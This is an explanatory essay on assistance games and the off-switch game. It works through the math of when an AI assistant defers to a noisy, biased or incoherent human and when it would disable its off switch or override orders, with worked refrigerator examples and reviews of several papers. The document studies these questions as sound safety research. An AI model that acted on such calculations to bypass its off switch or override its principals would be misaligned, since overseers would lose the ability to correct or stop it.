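# Whether approximately rational humans suffice for the safety benefits of assistance games

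## Assistance games and four kinds of human

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and an AI assistant that share a goal only the person knows. The assistant has to infer the goal from what the person does. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced the model in 2016 to study value alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. The model matters for safety because an assistant that is unsure of its goal has, in theory, reasons to accept correction, ask before it acts and leave its off switch working. This argument depends on the person being at least approximately rational.

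Suppose a household assistant is about to clear out the refrigerator and its owner presses the off switch. The owner may have noticed that the assistant has mistaken a sourdough starter for rubbish, in which case it should stop. Or the owner may have hit the switch by accident while reaching for the light, in which case stopping leaves the refrigerator uncleared and gains nothing. The assistant can't tell which happened. If the owner hits the switch by accident often enough, an assistant built to serve the owner's preferences has a reason to ignore the switch or disconnect it. Because people make mistakes, the safety of the design seems to depend on how good the owner's choices are.

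### The game and one step of learning

The formal definition comes from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which was also the model's first name. A game consists of:

- a set of states of the world, and a rule giving the probability of each next state once both players have acted;
- a set of actions for the human and another for the assistant;
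- a set of possible reward parameters θ, and one reward function, R(state, human's action, assistant's action; θ), which pays both players;
- a prior, meaning a probability distribution over the first state and θ that both players know;
- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

θ and the first state are drawn at random, and only the human sees θ. In every round, both players see the state, choose their actions and receive the same reward, and each sees what the other did. Because they share a reward, the human gains by teaching and the assistant gains by learning, even though neither player's objective includes teaching or learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that the two can play optimally while tracking only the current state and the assistant's current belief about θ, so all the assistant's learning can take place through updates to that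 belief.

Their example is small enough to work by hand. The human wants office supplies and values a paperclip at θ, a number between 0 and 1, and a staple at 1 − θ. The human goes first and can make two items in any mix. The assistant then makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If it initially treats every value of θ as equally likely, 90 of one kind are worth 45 on average, while 50 of each are always worth 50, so without further evidence it should make 50 of each.

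Now the human makes two staples. In the best pair of strategies for this game, which Russell (2019) works out in *Human Compatible*, the human makes two staples when θ is below 0.446, two paperclips when it is above 0.554, and one of each in between. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each θ by the probability that a human with that θ would have acted this way. For two staples, that probability is 1 below 0.446 and 0 above it, so the assistant's belief shrinks to the range from 0 to 0.446, with an average of 0.223. The human's action has raised the expected payoff from 50 to about 70, which the assistant gets by making 90 staples.

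Those two staples would have meant something else from a different human. A person who ignored the assistant and made the more valuable item would make two staples whenever θ was below 0.5, so θ would average 0.25 in those cases. The assistant would learn nothing about θ from a person who picked at random. It therefore needs a human model, which is an assumption about how a person's reward function produces behaviour, and its update is only as good as that assumption. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes the general point that the assistant's belief depends on the human's whole policy as well as the observed action, because the policy determines how likely each action was.

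Few people propose building an advanced AI system that literally solves such games. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Dylan Hadfield-Menell called them primarily an analytical tool. He said that designing a present-day system this way would not by itself reduce the risk of human extinction, because the available methods of inference could not track the right kinds of uncertainty. The theory is still being developed, and *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gave the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a repeated version of the game.

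### Why uncertainty should make an assistant safer

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the model's inventors, bases the approach on three principles. The machine's only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences; it is initially uncertain what those preferences are; and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. Russell contrasts this with a machine that is certain of its objective. Shouting at such a machine to stop gives it no information about its objective, because it has no uncertainty to resolve.

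An assistant that might be wrong about what its owner wants should accept correction, because a correction is evidence that its plan was worse than it had estimated. It should also gather information before acting, by asking permission or doing a trial run, whenever what it learns could change what it does next. Finally, it should leave its off switch working, since the owner would use the switch to make the most important correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proves a version of this last claim for a single decision and a perfectly rational human.

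Uncertainty about its reward gives an assistant reason to defer to a human only when the human's behaviour is informative about that reward. An agent that cannot learn more about its reward can replace all the possibilities with their average and act as if it were certain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the off switch with lightning. A bolt that disables the assistant is no more likely to strike during a bad plan than a good one, so the assistant has no reason to welcome it. The same is true of a human who presses the switch at random. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the same two requirements, calibrated uncertainty in the agent and sufficiently rational interventions by the human, and notes that deference degrades when either weakens.

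### Four kinds of human

A perfectly rational owner lets the assistant go ahead whenever its plan is better than stopping, and switches it off otherwise. The simplest proofs assume such an owner, though nobody thinks one exists.

A noisily rational owner picks better options more often than worse ones and errs less as errors get costlier. The usual formula is the Boltzmann distribution, which makes the probability of each option proportional to exp(value/β). If the plan is worth U to the owner and switching off is worth 0, this comes to

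P(owner lets the plan go ahead) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where β is the noise level: 0 for a perfectly rational owner, and larger for a more random one. Say the clean refrigerator is worth 2. At β = 1 the owner lets the assistant carry on 88 times in 100 and stops it by mistake the other 12. At β = 4 the mistakes rise to 38 in 100. Raise the value of the plan to 10 and they drop to about 1 in 22,000 at the lower noise level and 1 in 13 at the higher. Only the ratio of U to β enters the formula, so a noise level means little until one knows the stakes.

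Noise also weakens the evidence the assistant gets from the human's choice. If the assistant thinks the plan is equally likely to be worth 2 or −2, seeing the human press the switch raises the probability of −2 from 50% to 88% at β = 1, but only to 62% at β = 4. Other formulas describe a similar human. For example, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds normally distributed noise to the human's utility and has the human decide based on the noisy value.

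A systematically biased owner errs consistently in one direction. Suppose the noise of the work is worth −3 to the owner tonight and the clean refrigerator is worth 5 tomorrow, so the plan is again worth 2. A short-sighted owner who counts tomorrow's benefit at half its value weighs 2.5 against 3 and presses the switch every night. Repetition does not average this error out, because it isn't random. An assistant that expects only random errors will take the presses as evidence that the owner does not want a clean refrigerator, and will become surer of this the longer it watches.

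An incoherent owner has preferences that no single reward function can represent, even after allowing for random slips. This owner would rather have the job done tonight than tomorrow, tomorrow rather than never, and never rather than tonight, so no assignment of rewards to the three outcomes can match the preferences. As *The Specification Trap* (2025) points out, being unsure which utility function a person has is different from being unsure whether the person has one, and the standard game models only the first kind of uncertainty. Preferences can also change without being incoherent. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let θ take a new value every round, but their human is coherent within each round. They require the whole sequence of preferences to be fixed before play begins, and they prove that there are fundamental limits to learning when earlier interactions can influence later preferences.

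Bias and incoherence are hard to tell apart in practice. Russell discusses an experiment in which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman had people hold a hand in painfully cold water, once for 60 seconds at 14 °C and once for the same 60 seconds followed by 30 more at 15 °C. Asked which they would repeat, the great majority chose the longer trial. Kahneman's explanation is that people remember the worst and last moments and mostly neglect duration. The choice is a bias if we call it a mistake, but it looks more like incoherence if, as Kahneman sometimes says, a person contains an experiencing self and a remembering self whose preferences conflict. Russell adds that people need not value an experience by adding up its moments, in which case the choice may be perfectly rational. An assistant would have to adopt one of these interpretations before it could learn anything from the choice. Some theorists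 go further and argue that it is never possible to identify a person's reward function from behaviour alone.

### What the proviso says

"Approximately rational" can therefore describe someone whose choices are slightly noisy, someone with a mild bias, or someone whose preferences are occasionally circular. A result about one may not hold for the others.

The original wording does not settle which is intended. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' key assumption is that the human acts "at least probabilistically, in accordance with a utility function", which they describe as being approximately rational. Taken literally, this is a weak condition. An owner with a noise level of 100 meets it, despite stopping a plan worth 2 almost half the time. The short-sighted owner also meets it, because those choices fit a utility function, though not the one that measures what the owner will be glad of tomorrow.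 Only the incoherent owner clearly fails. The argument for deference requires more than this, and elsewhere in the paper Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that the human must be "not too irrational" and that the assistant must assume the human is effective at choosing what the human prefers. The wording does not quantify how effective.

In *Human Compatible*, Russell compares the assumption of a rational human to an engineer's assumption of a perfectly rigid beam, which is useful if it is close enough to reality. He says the human case is probably much worse, because people are not even close to rational. Russell estimates that a lifetime contains about twenty trillion choices of muscle movement, far too many for anyone to optimize. People cope by working inside nested routines, such as finishing a sentence or cooking dinner, without considering most of what they could do instead. They also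 act in anger and regret it. Russell writes that the insights from the theorems survive "a certain degree of randomness in human behavior", but that it is far from clear what happens with more realistic complexities.

Russell would include people's irrationality in the machine's model of them. When the Go champion Lee Sedol played a move that guaranteed defeat against the program AlphaGo, the sensible inference was that Lee wanted to win but could not see far enough ahead. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) makes the same argument about the loser of a chess game and concludes that machines must take into account "the actual cognitive mechanisms of humans". *Human Compatible* presents this as a very serious research problem for psychology and neuroscience as well as AI. It concedes that machines are unlikely to have a complete model of human cognition soon, and proposes starting with the major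 ways people depart from rationality. Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* cites extensions of the assistance game to imperfectly rational people and to people who do not know their own preferences.

People must still have roughly coherent and more or less stable preferences about the future, which Russell counts among the assumptions without which "we might as well go home". On this view, people may choose very badly, provided that they have such preferences and the machine has a good enough account of how their choices fail to serve them. This demands much less of the human than the phrase "approximately rational" suggests, and much more of whoever builds the human model.

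### Whether the assistant defers, and whether deferring helps

Whether assistance games "work" for irrational people can mean two things. The first is whether the assistant still defers, letting the owner's decision stand when it could have acted without it. That depends on the assistant's model of the owner. The second is whether the owner is better off as a result, which depends on the actual owner. Russell reports a separate result for each. An assistant that is uncertain of the human's preferences has a non-negative incentive to let itself be switched off, and, under certain assumptions about its prior, an assistant that solves the game has non-negative value to the human.

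An assistant can obey its off switch and still serve its owner badly. If it takes a careless owner for a careful one, it will stop at every press, and the refrigerator will stay dirty. With a short-sighted owner, the switch may work for years while the owner regrets most uses of it. Refusing to defer is sometimes right. Russell, for example, does not want an autonomous car to let a naughty two-year-old switch it off in the middle of the freeway. But an assistant that takes a careful owner for a careless one may ignore the press that would have saved the sourdough starter. Wrongly ignoring the switch is harder to repair than wrongly obeying it. An owner who has stopped a good plan can usually start it again the next day, but one whose assistant has wrongly learned to disregard the switch has lost the simplest way to correct it.

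## The off switch when the human errs at random

The household assistant is planning to clear out the refrigerator, and it thinks there is a 20% chance that the jar at the back holds the sourdough starter. The job's value to the owner, U, is +2 if the jar is rubbish and −3 if it holds the starter, so the assistant's expected value for U is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−3) = +1. The owner knows what is in the jar.

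In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the assistant three options. It can start at once by disabling the switch or otherwise bypassing the owner, which yields U. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can announce the plan and wait for the owner to either let it go ahead or press the switch.

The value of waiting depends on the owner. Let π(U) be the probability that the owner lets the plan go ahead when it is worth U. Waiting yields U with that probability and 0 otherwise, so the incentive to defer is

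Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

where E is an average over the assistant's belief about U. The max is the value of the assistant's best option without asking, which in this case is to start at once for an expected 1. The assistant waits if Δ is positive and takes that best option if Δ is negative.

If the assistant would otherwise start at once, the owner can only stop it. Δ can then also be written as the expected harm prevented by stopping bad plans minus the expected benefit lost by stopping good ones, which is often easier to read.

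### A rational owner compared with lightning

With a perfectly rational owner, waiting yields max(U, 0), which is always at least U and at least 0. Its average is therefore at least E[U] and at least 0, so Δ is never negative. This is the first theorem of *The Off-Switch Game*.

If the assistant thinks U could have either sign, Δ is strictly positive. It equals the expected benefit of good plans or the expected harm of bad ones, whichever is smaller. In the example these are 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, so Δ is 0.60. An assistant that was 99% sure the jar was rubbish would still wait, but Δ would be only 0.03. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the result to the decision-theory theorem that free information never has a negative expected value. Here, the owner's decision is free information about the sign of U.

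Now let lightning decide. If the assistant survives with probability p whatever U is, waiting is worth pE[U], and

Δ = pE[U] − max(E[U], 0)

Δ is never positive in this case. In the example, with a 1% chance of a strike, waiting to see whether lightning hits is worth 0.99 and starting at once is worth 1, so Δ is −0.01. If the owner pressed the switch half the time regardless of the plan, Δ would fall to −0.50.

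### An assistant that is certain

An assistant that is certain of U has nothing to learn from the owner's decision. If U is positive, it can get U by starting at once, while waiting yields only π(U)U, so Δ = −U(1 − π(U)). If U is negative, it can get 0 by switching itself off, and waiting again yields π(U)U, so Δ = π(U)U. Either way Δ is negative if there is any chance that the owner will choose wrongly, and zero if there is none. (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues print these two cases the wrong way round, which would make Δ positive whenever the owner might err, but the conclusion they draw is correct.)

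Even a tiny chance of error can make the assistant bypass the owner, because the game has no penalty for disabling the switch. If the assistant is certain that the job is worth 2 and the owner errs once in a thousand times, Δ is −0.002, which is enough. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention adding a penalty as a possible extension, and any penalty above 0.002 would reverse the decision in this example.

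Bypassing the owner does no harm if the assistant is right about U, but an assistant that is certain and wrong will reason the same way and disable the switch meant for this case. Because U is the value of a particular plan, being certain of it also takes more than knowing the owner's preferences. An assistant might know exactly how much its owner loves the starter and still not know which jar it is in. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that an off switch can therefore be useful even when the assistant knows the owner's utility function.

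An assistant that is uncertain about U can have a reason to wait even if the human makes some errors. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, a profile of Hadfield-Menell for general readers, an AI will leave its off switch alone only if it believes that the human is perfectly rational. This is true only if the assistant is certain about U.

### Where deference stops

How much error it can put up with depends on the form the error takes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume Boltzmann errors, with π(U) given by the formula in the previous section. The refrigerator example then gives these values:

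| Noise level β | Good plan goes ahead | Bad plan goes ahead | Harm prevented | Benefit forfeited | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (rational) | 100% | 0% | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 88% | 5% | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 73% | 18% | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 66% | 27% | 0.44 | 0.54 | −0.10 |
| no limit (random) | 50% | 50% | 0.30 | 0.80 | −0.50 |

Most of the decline comes from good plans that the owner stops by mistake. Even at β = 3, the owner prevents almost three quarters of the harm that a perfectly rational owner would prevent. But good plans are four times as common as bad ones here, and at this β the owner stops a third of the good ones.

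Δ changes sign near β = 2.3. It is +0.018 at β = 2.2 and −0.018 at β = 2.4. The owners at these two noise levels behave almost identically. The first allows a good plan 71 times in 100 and stops a bad one 80 times in 100, while the second does so 70 and 78 times. Yet the assistant leaves the off switch working for the first owner and bypasses it for the second. The incentive to defer shrinks smoothly as the human gets noisier, but the decision to defer flips at a threshold. An assistant that has always deferred may therefore be close to that threshold without its behaviour showing it.

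If the assistant's model of the owner is accurate, its choice at the threshold matters little, because deferring and acting are worth nearly the same. The larger losses come from a very inaccurate model. If the assistant mistakes a perfectly rational owner for one with β = 3, it starts at once, and the owner loses 0.60 on average. If it makes the opposite mistake, it waits, and the owner loses 0.10.

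That comparison can reverse with different numbers. When an autonomous car carries a toddler, the car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler would press the off switch more or less at random. Deferring to the toddler would lose a great deal and prevent almost no harm, so treating the toddler as rational would be the worse mistake.

The Boltzmann formula also makes deference more robust when the stakes are higher. If both values of U are ten times larger, the threshold rises tenfold, to about β = 23. The assistant would then obey an owner with β = 3 about a plan worth +20 or −30, though it would overrule the same owner about the refrigerator. This is convenient for safety, but it follows from the assumption that people make fewer mistakes when more depends on the decision, which isn't true of the toddler.

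### When the belief is a normal distribution

The second theorem of *The Off-Switch Game* covers an assistant whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². In that case

Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(correction)

Here π′ is the slope of π, the rate at which the probability of letting the plan go ahead rises with U. A correction is a decision by the owner that overrides what the assistant would have done by itself. The owner corrects the assistant by pressing the switch if μ is positive, and by letting the plan go ahead if μ is negative.

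The product |μ| Pr(correction) is what the corrections would cost if they were as random as lightning. They would then throw away an average of |μ| each time. The product σ²E[π′] is the value the corrections have because they are not random. To see where it comes from, note that for any belief

E[π(U)U] = E[π(U)]E[U] + Cov(π(U), U)

where the covariance measures how far the owner's permission goes along with the value of the plan. For a normal distribution this covariance is exactly σ²E[π′]. Subtracting the better of μ and 0 from E[π(U)]E[U] leaves −μ(1 − E[π]) if μ is positive and μE[π] if it is negative. Both are equal to −|μ| Pr(correction).

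The variance σ² measures how uncertain the assistant is about the plan's value, and the average slope measures how much the owner's decision reflects that value. For a Boltzmann owner, the average slope is E[π(1 − π)]/β. It falls as the owner gets noisier, and it is also low if the owner is almost sure to make the same decision regardless of the plan's value. If the average slope is negative, meaning that the owner tends to stop the better plans, Δ is also negative.

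In the refrigerator example, U has a mean of 1 and a variance of 4, so we can compare it with a normal belief that has the same mean and variance. For the normal belief, with a perfectly rational owner, the corrections are worth about 0.70 and the lightning loss is about 0.31, so Δ is 0.40. At β = 1 the figures are 0.56 and 0.35, and Δ is 0.21. At β = 2 both are 0.40, and Δ is zero.

That last figure is an instance of a simple rule. With a normal belief and a Boltzmann owner, the assistant has a positive incentive to defer exactly when

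β < σ² / (2|μ|)

The reason is easiest to see if μ is positive and we compare a plan worth u with one worth −u. Under the assistant's belief, the good plan is more likely than the bad one by a factor of exp(2μu/σ²). The owner is more likely to decide correctly than wrongly by a factor of exp(u/β). Deferring is better if the second factor is larger than the first. Both exponents are proportional to u, so which factor is larger doesn't depend on the size of u.

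The assistant's tolerance for noise is therefore proportional to the variance of its estimate and inversely proportional to the size of its average estimate. If μ is zero, there is no limit, because the assistant has no preferred option for the owner's errors to lead it away from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that uncertainty beyond what the evidence warrants makes an assistant less useful, so designers should not simply make assistants as uncertain as possible.

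The limit is β = 2 under the normal belief and about 2.3 under the original belief, which has only two possible values. The two beliefs have the same mean and variance, so the shape of the belief also affects the limit, though only slightly here.

### Errors that don't follow the Boltzmann formula

Normal distributions and Boltzmann errors are convenient assumptions, but there is no particular reason to expect either in practice. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) try to avoid both assumptions in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*. They treat the problem as a Bayesian game, in which chance first draws facts that some players cannot see. Here chance draws U and then the human's type, and the assistant has to choose without seeing either.

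Wängberg and colleagues use an odd model of human irrationality. The human is rational with some probability and otherwise "anti-rational", maximizing −U. If an owner hits the off switch while reaching for the light, the model treats the owner at that moment as an opponent who wants the refrigerator to stay dirty, which makes the game between owner and assistant zero-sum. Game theory assumes rational players, so Wängberg and colleagues needed a goal that would make each mistake the rational choice. In a single decision between two options, this assumption doesn't change the calculation, because a wrong choice has the same consequences whether it is accidental or malicious.

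The chance of a mistake can differ between good and bad plans. An assistant that would otherwise start at once should defer when

(expected harm of bad plans) × (chance that the owner stops a bad plan) > (expected benefit of good plans) × (chance that the owner stops a good plan)

This follows directly from the payoffs, although the formulas in the paper's main theorem and corollary contain slips. In the refrigerator example, the expected harm is 0.6 and the expected benefit is 1.6. If the owner errs equally often on good and bad plans, the assistant should defer as long as the error rate is below 0.6/2.2, or 27%. If the assistant is 99% sure that the jar is rubbish, the limit drops to 1.5%, so it should not defer even to an owner who is right 98% of the time.

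When good and bad plans have equal stakes, the rule is simply to defer if the owner is more likely to be right than the assistant's own best guess. Machine learning has a closely related rule in learning to defer, where a system passes some of its cases to a human expert. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) explains that the system should hand over a prediction when the human's chance of being right exceeds the system's confidence in its own most likely answer. The paper adds that a human can beat an ideal predictor only by having information the predictor lacks. In the off-switch game, this information is the value of U.

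Wängberg and colleagues claim that, for any belief and any pattern of human error, the assistant's choice depends on only five numbers: the probability that the plan is good, the average value of a good plan, the average value of a bad plan, and the probability that the human is rational in each case. This is true only if the chance of error doesn't vary with the size of the stakes among good plans or among bad ones. It does vary for a Boltzmann-rational human, who errs less often when the stakes are higher.

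If a good plan is equally likely to be worth 1 or 9, an owner with β = 2 allows the small benefit 62% of the time and the large one 99% of the time, so the decision is worth 4.76 on average. Multiplying the average benefit of 5 by the average chance of permission gives only 4.03. Using only the five numbers therefore understates the case for deferring to people who take more care when more is at stake. The calculation is exact for the refrigerator, where there is only one good value and one bad one.

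### Preferences learned from noisy choices

So far the assistant has started with a given belief about U. In practice it would have to form that belief from what the owner has said or done, which would also be noisy. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) add this step in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*. They criticize Wängberg and colleagues for the anti-rational human, which they find counterintuitive, and for an assistant that never learns anything about the human's preferences.

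In their example, the human wants to make a good risotto and compares pairs of recipes that differ only in the amount of butter. These comparisons are the human's message to the assistant, which fits a Gaussian process to them. This statistical model estimates how much the human would like each amount of butter and measures how uncertain each estimate is. The assistant then proposes a new recipe, and it can go ahead with that recipe, keep the human's current one, or let the human decide. Normally distributed noise affects both the human's comparisons and the human's final decision.

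Noise therefore pulls in two directions. A noisy final decision is less worth waiting for, but noisy comparisons leave the assistant less sure of what the human likes, which gives it more reason to wait. Benavoli and colleagues prove results for four cases:

| | Assistant has no uncertainty | Assistant is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| **Rational human** | Deferring is as good as the best alternative | Deferring is always optimal |
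| **Noisy human** | Deferring is never optimal | Deferring is optimal if the human's noisy decision is worth at least as much as acting or stopping |

With a noisy human, uncertainty is thus necessary for deference but not sufficient. This result and those for a rational human agree with *The Off-Switch Game*, although the noise has a different shape. The thresholds are also similar. If the assistant thinks the new recipe is better by 1 on average, with a variance of 4, the incentive to defer disappears when the noise in the human's comparison reaches a standard deviation of about 3.3. For the same belief, the Boltzmann threshold of β = 2 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.6.

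Benavoli and colleagues also consider a human who makes no random errors but can't tell two recipes apart when their values are too close, and so declines to choose. They count this indecision as a small loss. An assistant that is certain of the human's preferences then has a reason to bypass the human on close calls, but not on others. Its reason is the chance of a mistake in the decision at hand, and a human who is bad at close calls may be perfectly reliable about large differences.

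Asking also takes up the human's time. Benavoli and colleagues subtract a penalty for each message, and since deferring requires one more message than acting, the assistant defers only if Δ is at least as large as that penalty. With this penalty, an assistant with no uncertainty never defers, even to a perfectly rational human, because its Δ is at most zero. An uncertain assistant defers less often. In the refrigerator example, a penalty of 0.1 lowers the noise threshold from about 2.3 to about 1.8, and a penalty above 0.6 stops the assistant from asking even if the owner never errs.

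They conclude that a human who values the off switch should not penalize messages. This advice is hard to follow to the letter, because interruptions do inconvenience people, and an assistant that ignored this would misjudge its owner's preferences. A more modest version seems right, which is that an owner who scolds the assistant for every question should expect it to ask fewer.

Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations to see how the theory works with an imperfect learner. In each, they drew a random utility function, generated 30 noisy preferences from it, and had four versions of the assistant decide whether to act, do nothing or defer. One version kept only its best estimate of the utility function, which they treat as equivalent to training a neural network to make point predictions. The other three used different approximations to a full probability distribution.

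The version without an uncertainty estimate never deferred. The proof shows that such an assistant can't defer to a noisy human, so the simulations illustrate the theorem without adding independent evidence for it. The comparison among the other three versions is more informative. Their decisions differed relatively little, though the method that used the most computation came closest to the optimum. This suggests that a rough estimate of uncertainty may be enough to preserve much of the incentive to defer.

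All three knew how noisy the human was and what distribution the utility functions came from. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that such shared knowledge of the prior is unlikely in real applications. Their follow-up, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, draws on the result to argue that designers should not estimate human utility with a model that makes only point predictions. This doesn't exclude all neural networks, because a network can also output a probability distribution. On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell similarly called for heavy investment in estimating uncertainty about utilities.

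### Other ways to find out

In the off-switch game, the assistant can learn more about U only by letting the human decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation. An assistant with another source of information might disable its switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* treats the absence of other sources as a third condition for deference, in addition to calibrated uncertainty and a sufficiently rational human.

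Human error makes this condition matter more. If the assistant can reliably identify the starter by opening the jar and smelling it, it can do the job when it is good and skip it when it is bad, which is worth 1.6 on average. Deferring to a perfectly rational owner is also worth 1.6, so the assistant gains nothing by investigating for itself. Deferring to an owner with β = 1 is worth only 1.38. The assistant would then do better to disable the switch, smell the jar and act on what it finds, even though Δ is well above zero at 0.38. The owner would also do better, provided the assistant identifies the starter correctly.

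## How learning from repeated orders reduces deference

An assistant that can't smell the jar may still learn what is in it from the owner's past decisions. Suppose the owner puts a jar of the same stuff at the back of the refrigerator every week, and each time the assistant must decide whether to clear it out. As before, clearing it out is worth +2 if the stuff is rubbish and −3 if it is sourdough starter, and the owner's noise level is β = 1.

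The incentive to defer, Δ, now depends on how much the assistant has learned. It is +0.38 when the assistant is 80% sure that the job is good, +0.07 at 90%, zero just above 92%, and −0.18 at 98%. The owner is just as careful at 98% as at 80%, but there are fewer bad jobs to stop, and mistaken presses do slightly more harm.

A single permission can be enough to stop the assistant asking. This owner is about 19 times as likely to allow a good job as a bad one, so one permission raises the assistant's confidence that the job is good from 80% to almost 99%. If it considered only each week's payoff, it would never ask again. About one such permission in 75 is a slip, and in those cases the assistant would throw out the starter every week without asking. An assistant that plans ahead would ask for longer, because each answer also improves its later choices, but further answers become less valuable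 as it grows surer.

If the owner were perfectly rational, Δ would fall to zero and stay there, so the assistant would never have a reason to bypass the switch. A noisy owner's error rate may be low enough for the assistant to defer in the first week but too high by the second. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left repeated decisions and mistaken models to future work.

### Orders as evidence

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) took up both questions in *Should Robots be Obedient?* In their model, which they call a supervision POMDP, the human orders an action in every round, and the robot sees the order and then chooses any action it likes. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent can't see everything that matters. Here the robot can't see θ, a fixed list of weights for how much the human cares about each feature of an action.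 The reward is the weighted sum of the features.

Most of the analysis assumes that the robot's actions don't affect later rounds. The robot will see the next order whatever it does, so it has no reason to experiment and can take the best action given current evidence.

Milli and colleagues measure a robot's obedience, which is the probability that it follows an order, and its autonomy advantage, which is the extra reward it expects to earn compared with following the order. (They write the advantage as Δ, but it is a different quantity from the incentive to defer.) Since the human and the robot share a reward, a positive advantage means that the human is better off with this robot than with one that always obeys.

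The optimal robot averages over its beliefs about θ and takes the action with the highest expected reward. It can always choose to obey, so its advantage is never negative if its model is right. But it must sometimes disobey to gain any advantage. The central theorem is that the optimal robot obeys every order if and only if the human is perfectly rational.

One half of the proof concerns a rational human, who always gives the best order under the true θ. The robot can therefore rule out any θ under which an order it has received, including the latest, would not be best. The latest order is best under every θ that remains, so it is also best on average, and the robot obeys.

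If the human sometimes errs, the robot eventually estimates θ accurately enough to detect some of the errors, as long as its prior includes the true θ and the human's way of choosing stays the same. Overriding those orders then yields more reward than obeying them. In the long run the robot follows an order only when it is the best one, and its advantage over always obeying approaches the full difference in reward between perfect orders and the human's.

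In the off-switch game, an uncertain robot could still defer to a moderately noisy human. When the robot learns from repeated orders, any lasting noise, even if slight, eventually ends complete obedience. This benefits the human in this model because the robot disobeys only when it expects to do better than by obeying.

### Noisier humans and slower learning

By default, the simulations by Milli and colleagues use 10 actions, 10 features and β = 2, and draw θ and each action's features from standard normal distributions. By a rough calculation, a human with these settings orders the best action a little under half the time. A robot that has fully learned θ would therefore override more than half of the orders.

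Noisier humans make more errors for the robot to correct, so its eventual advantage over an obedient robot is larger. But their orders are also worse evidence about their preferences θ, so the robot takes longer to reach that advantage, and early on its advantage may be smaller than with a more careful human.

Averaging over every possible θ takes a lot of computation. A robot needs less computation if it uses maximum likelihood, which means picking the single θ that makes the orders so far most probable. Milli and colleagues prove that this robot will follow a noisily rational human's first order if any other robot acting on an estimate of θ would. It therefore defers at least as readily as those robots at the start, when it has the least evidence about θ.

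The maximum-likelihood robot also chooses the same actions if it assumes the wrong noise level β. The likelihood of each order depends on θ and β only through the ratio θ/β, so a robot that thinks the human is twice as noisy as she is will estimate weights twice as large. Doubling every weight doesn't change the ranking of the actions. A wrong β can change what the optimal robot does, because β determines how quickly the orders should outweigh its prior.

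This result is useful, but it only covers cases where the robot uses the right formula for human mistakes with a wrong number in it. A human whose mistakes don't follow the Boltzmann formula could still mislead the robot, and Milli and colleagues accept that people are not truly noisily rational. Even when the estimated weights rank actions correctly, their size is wrong, so a robot could misjudge whether avoiding a possible mistake is worth the fixed penalty for interrupting its owner.

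### Missing features

A worse problem arises when the robot cannot represent something the human cares about. Suppose the household assistant has features for freshness, smell and shelf space, but none for whether the contents of a jar are alive and worth feeding. Orders to keep the starter will look like mistakes to the assistant. It will try to explain them using the features it has, and then override some of them.

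In the simulations, a robot with missing features obeys less than it would with the true model, and its advantage can become negative, meaning the human would be better off with a robot that followed every order. A robot with irrelevant extra features obeys more, because it has more ways to make sense of an order, and its advantage still rises to the maximum. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of too many features.

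One proposed test for missing features has the robot obey its first ten orders, whatever they are. For each order, the robot then estimates the human's preferences, θ, from that order alone and checks whether it would have obeyed. A maximum-likelihood robot with the right features would nearly always have obeyed. If the robot would have disobeyed more than a small share of the ten orders, it concludes that its features are probably wrong and obeys all later orders. In simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

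The test relies on orders for actions that are not best under any θ. With a single feature, only the actions with the most and the least of it can be best, so eight of the ten possible orders fit no θ. With nine features, however, each of ten randomly generated actions is best under some θ. A robot that lacked one of the ten features would therefore pass the test, even if the missing feature was the one the human cared about most.

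Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) tried a related idea with real people in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. Their robot infers the human's noise level along with the objective. If the person's behavior looks very noisy under every objective in the robot's model, that is evidence that the model is missing something.

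Twelve people moved a robot arm holding a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's model included distance from the laptop but not distance from the person. When the participants protected the laptop, the robot inferred the right objective with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they kept the cup away from their own bodies, the robot correctly found that none of its objectives fitted well. But from a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, and the robot inferred from these with high confidence that the person was protecting the laptop.

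Bobu and colleagues warn that a robot can also mistake a missing feature for slight noise, especially if its model is flexible. If orders look erratic because the person is careless, the robot should rely on them less, but if the robot doesn't understand what the person cares about, it should rely less on its own judgement. A robot that attributes everything that surprises it to human error will therefore become more willing to override people when it understands them least.

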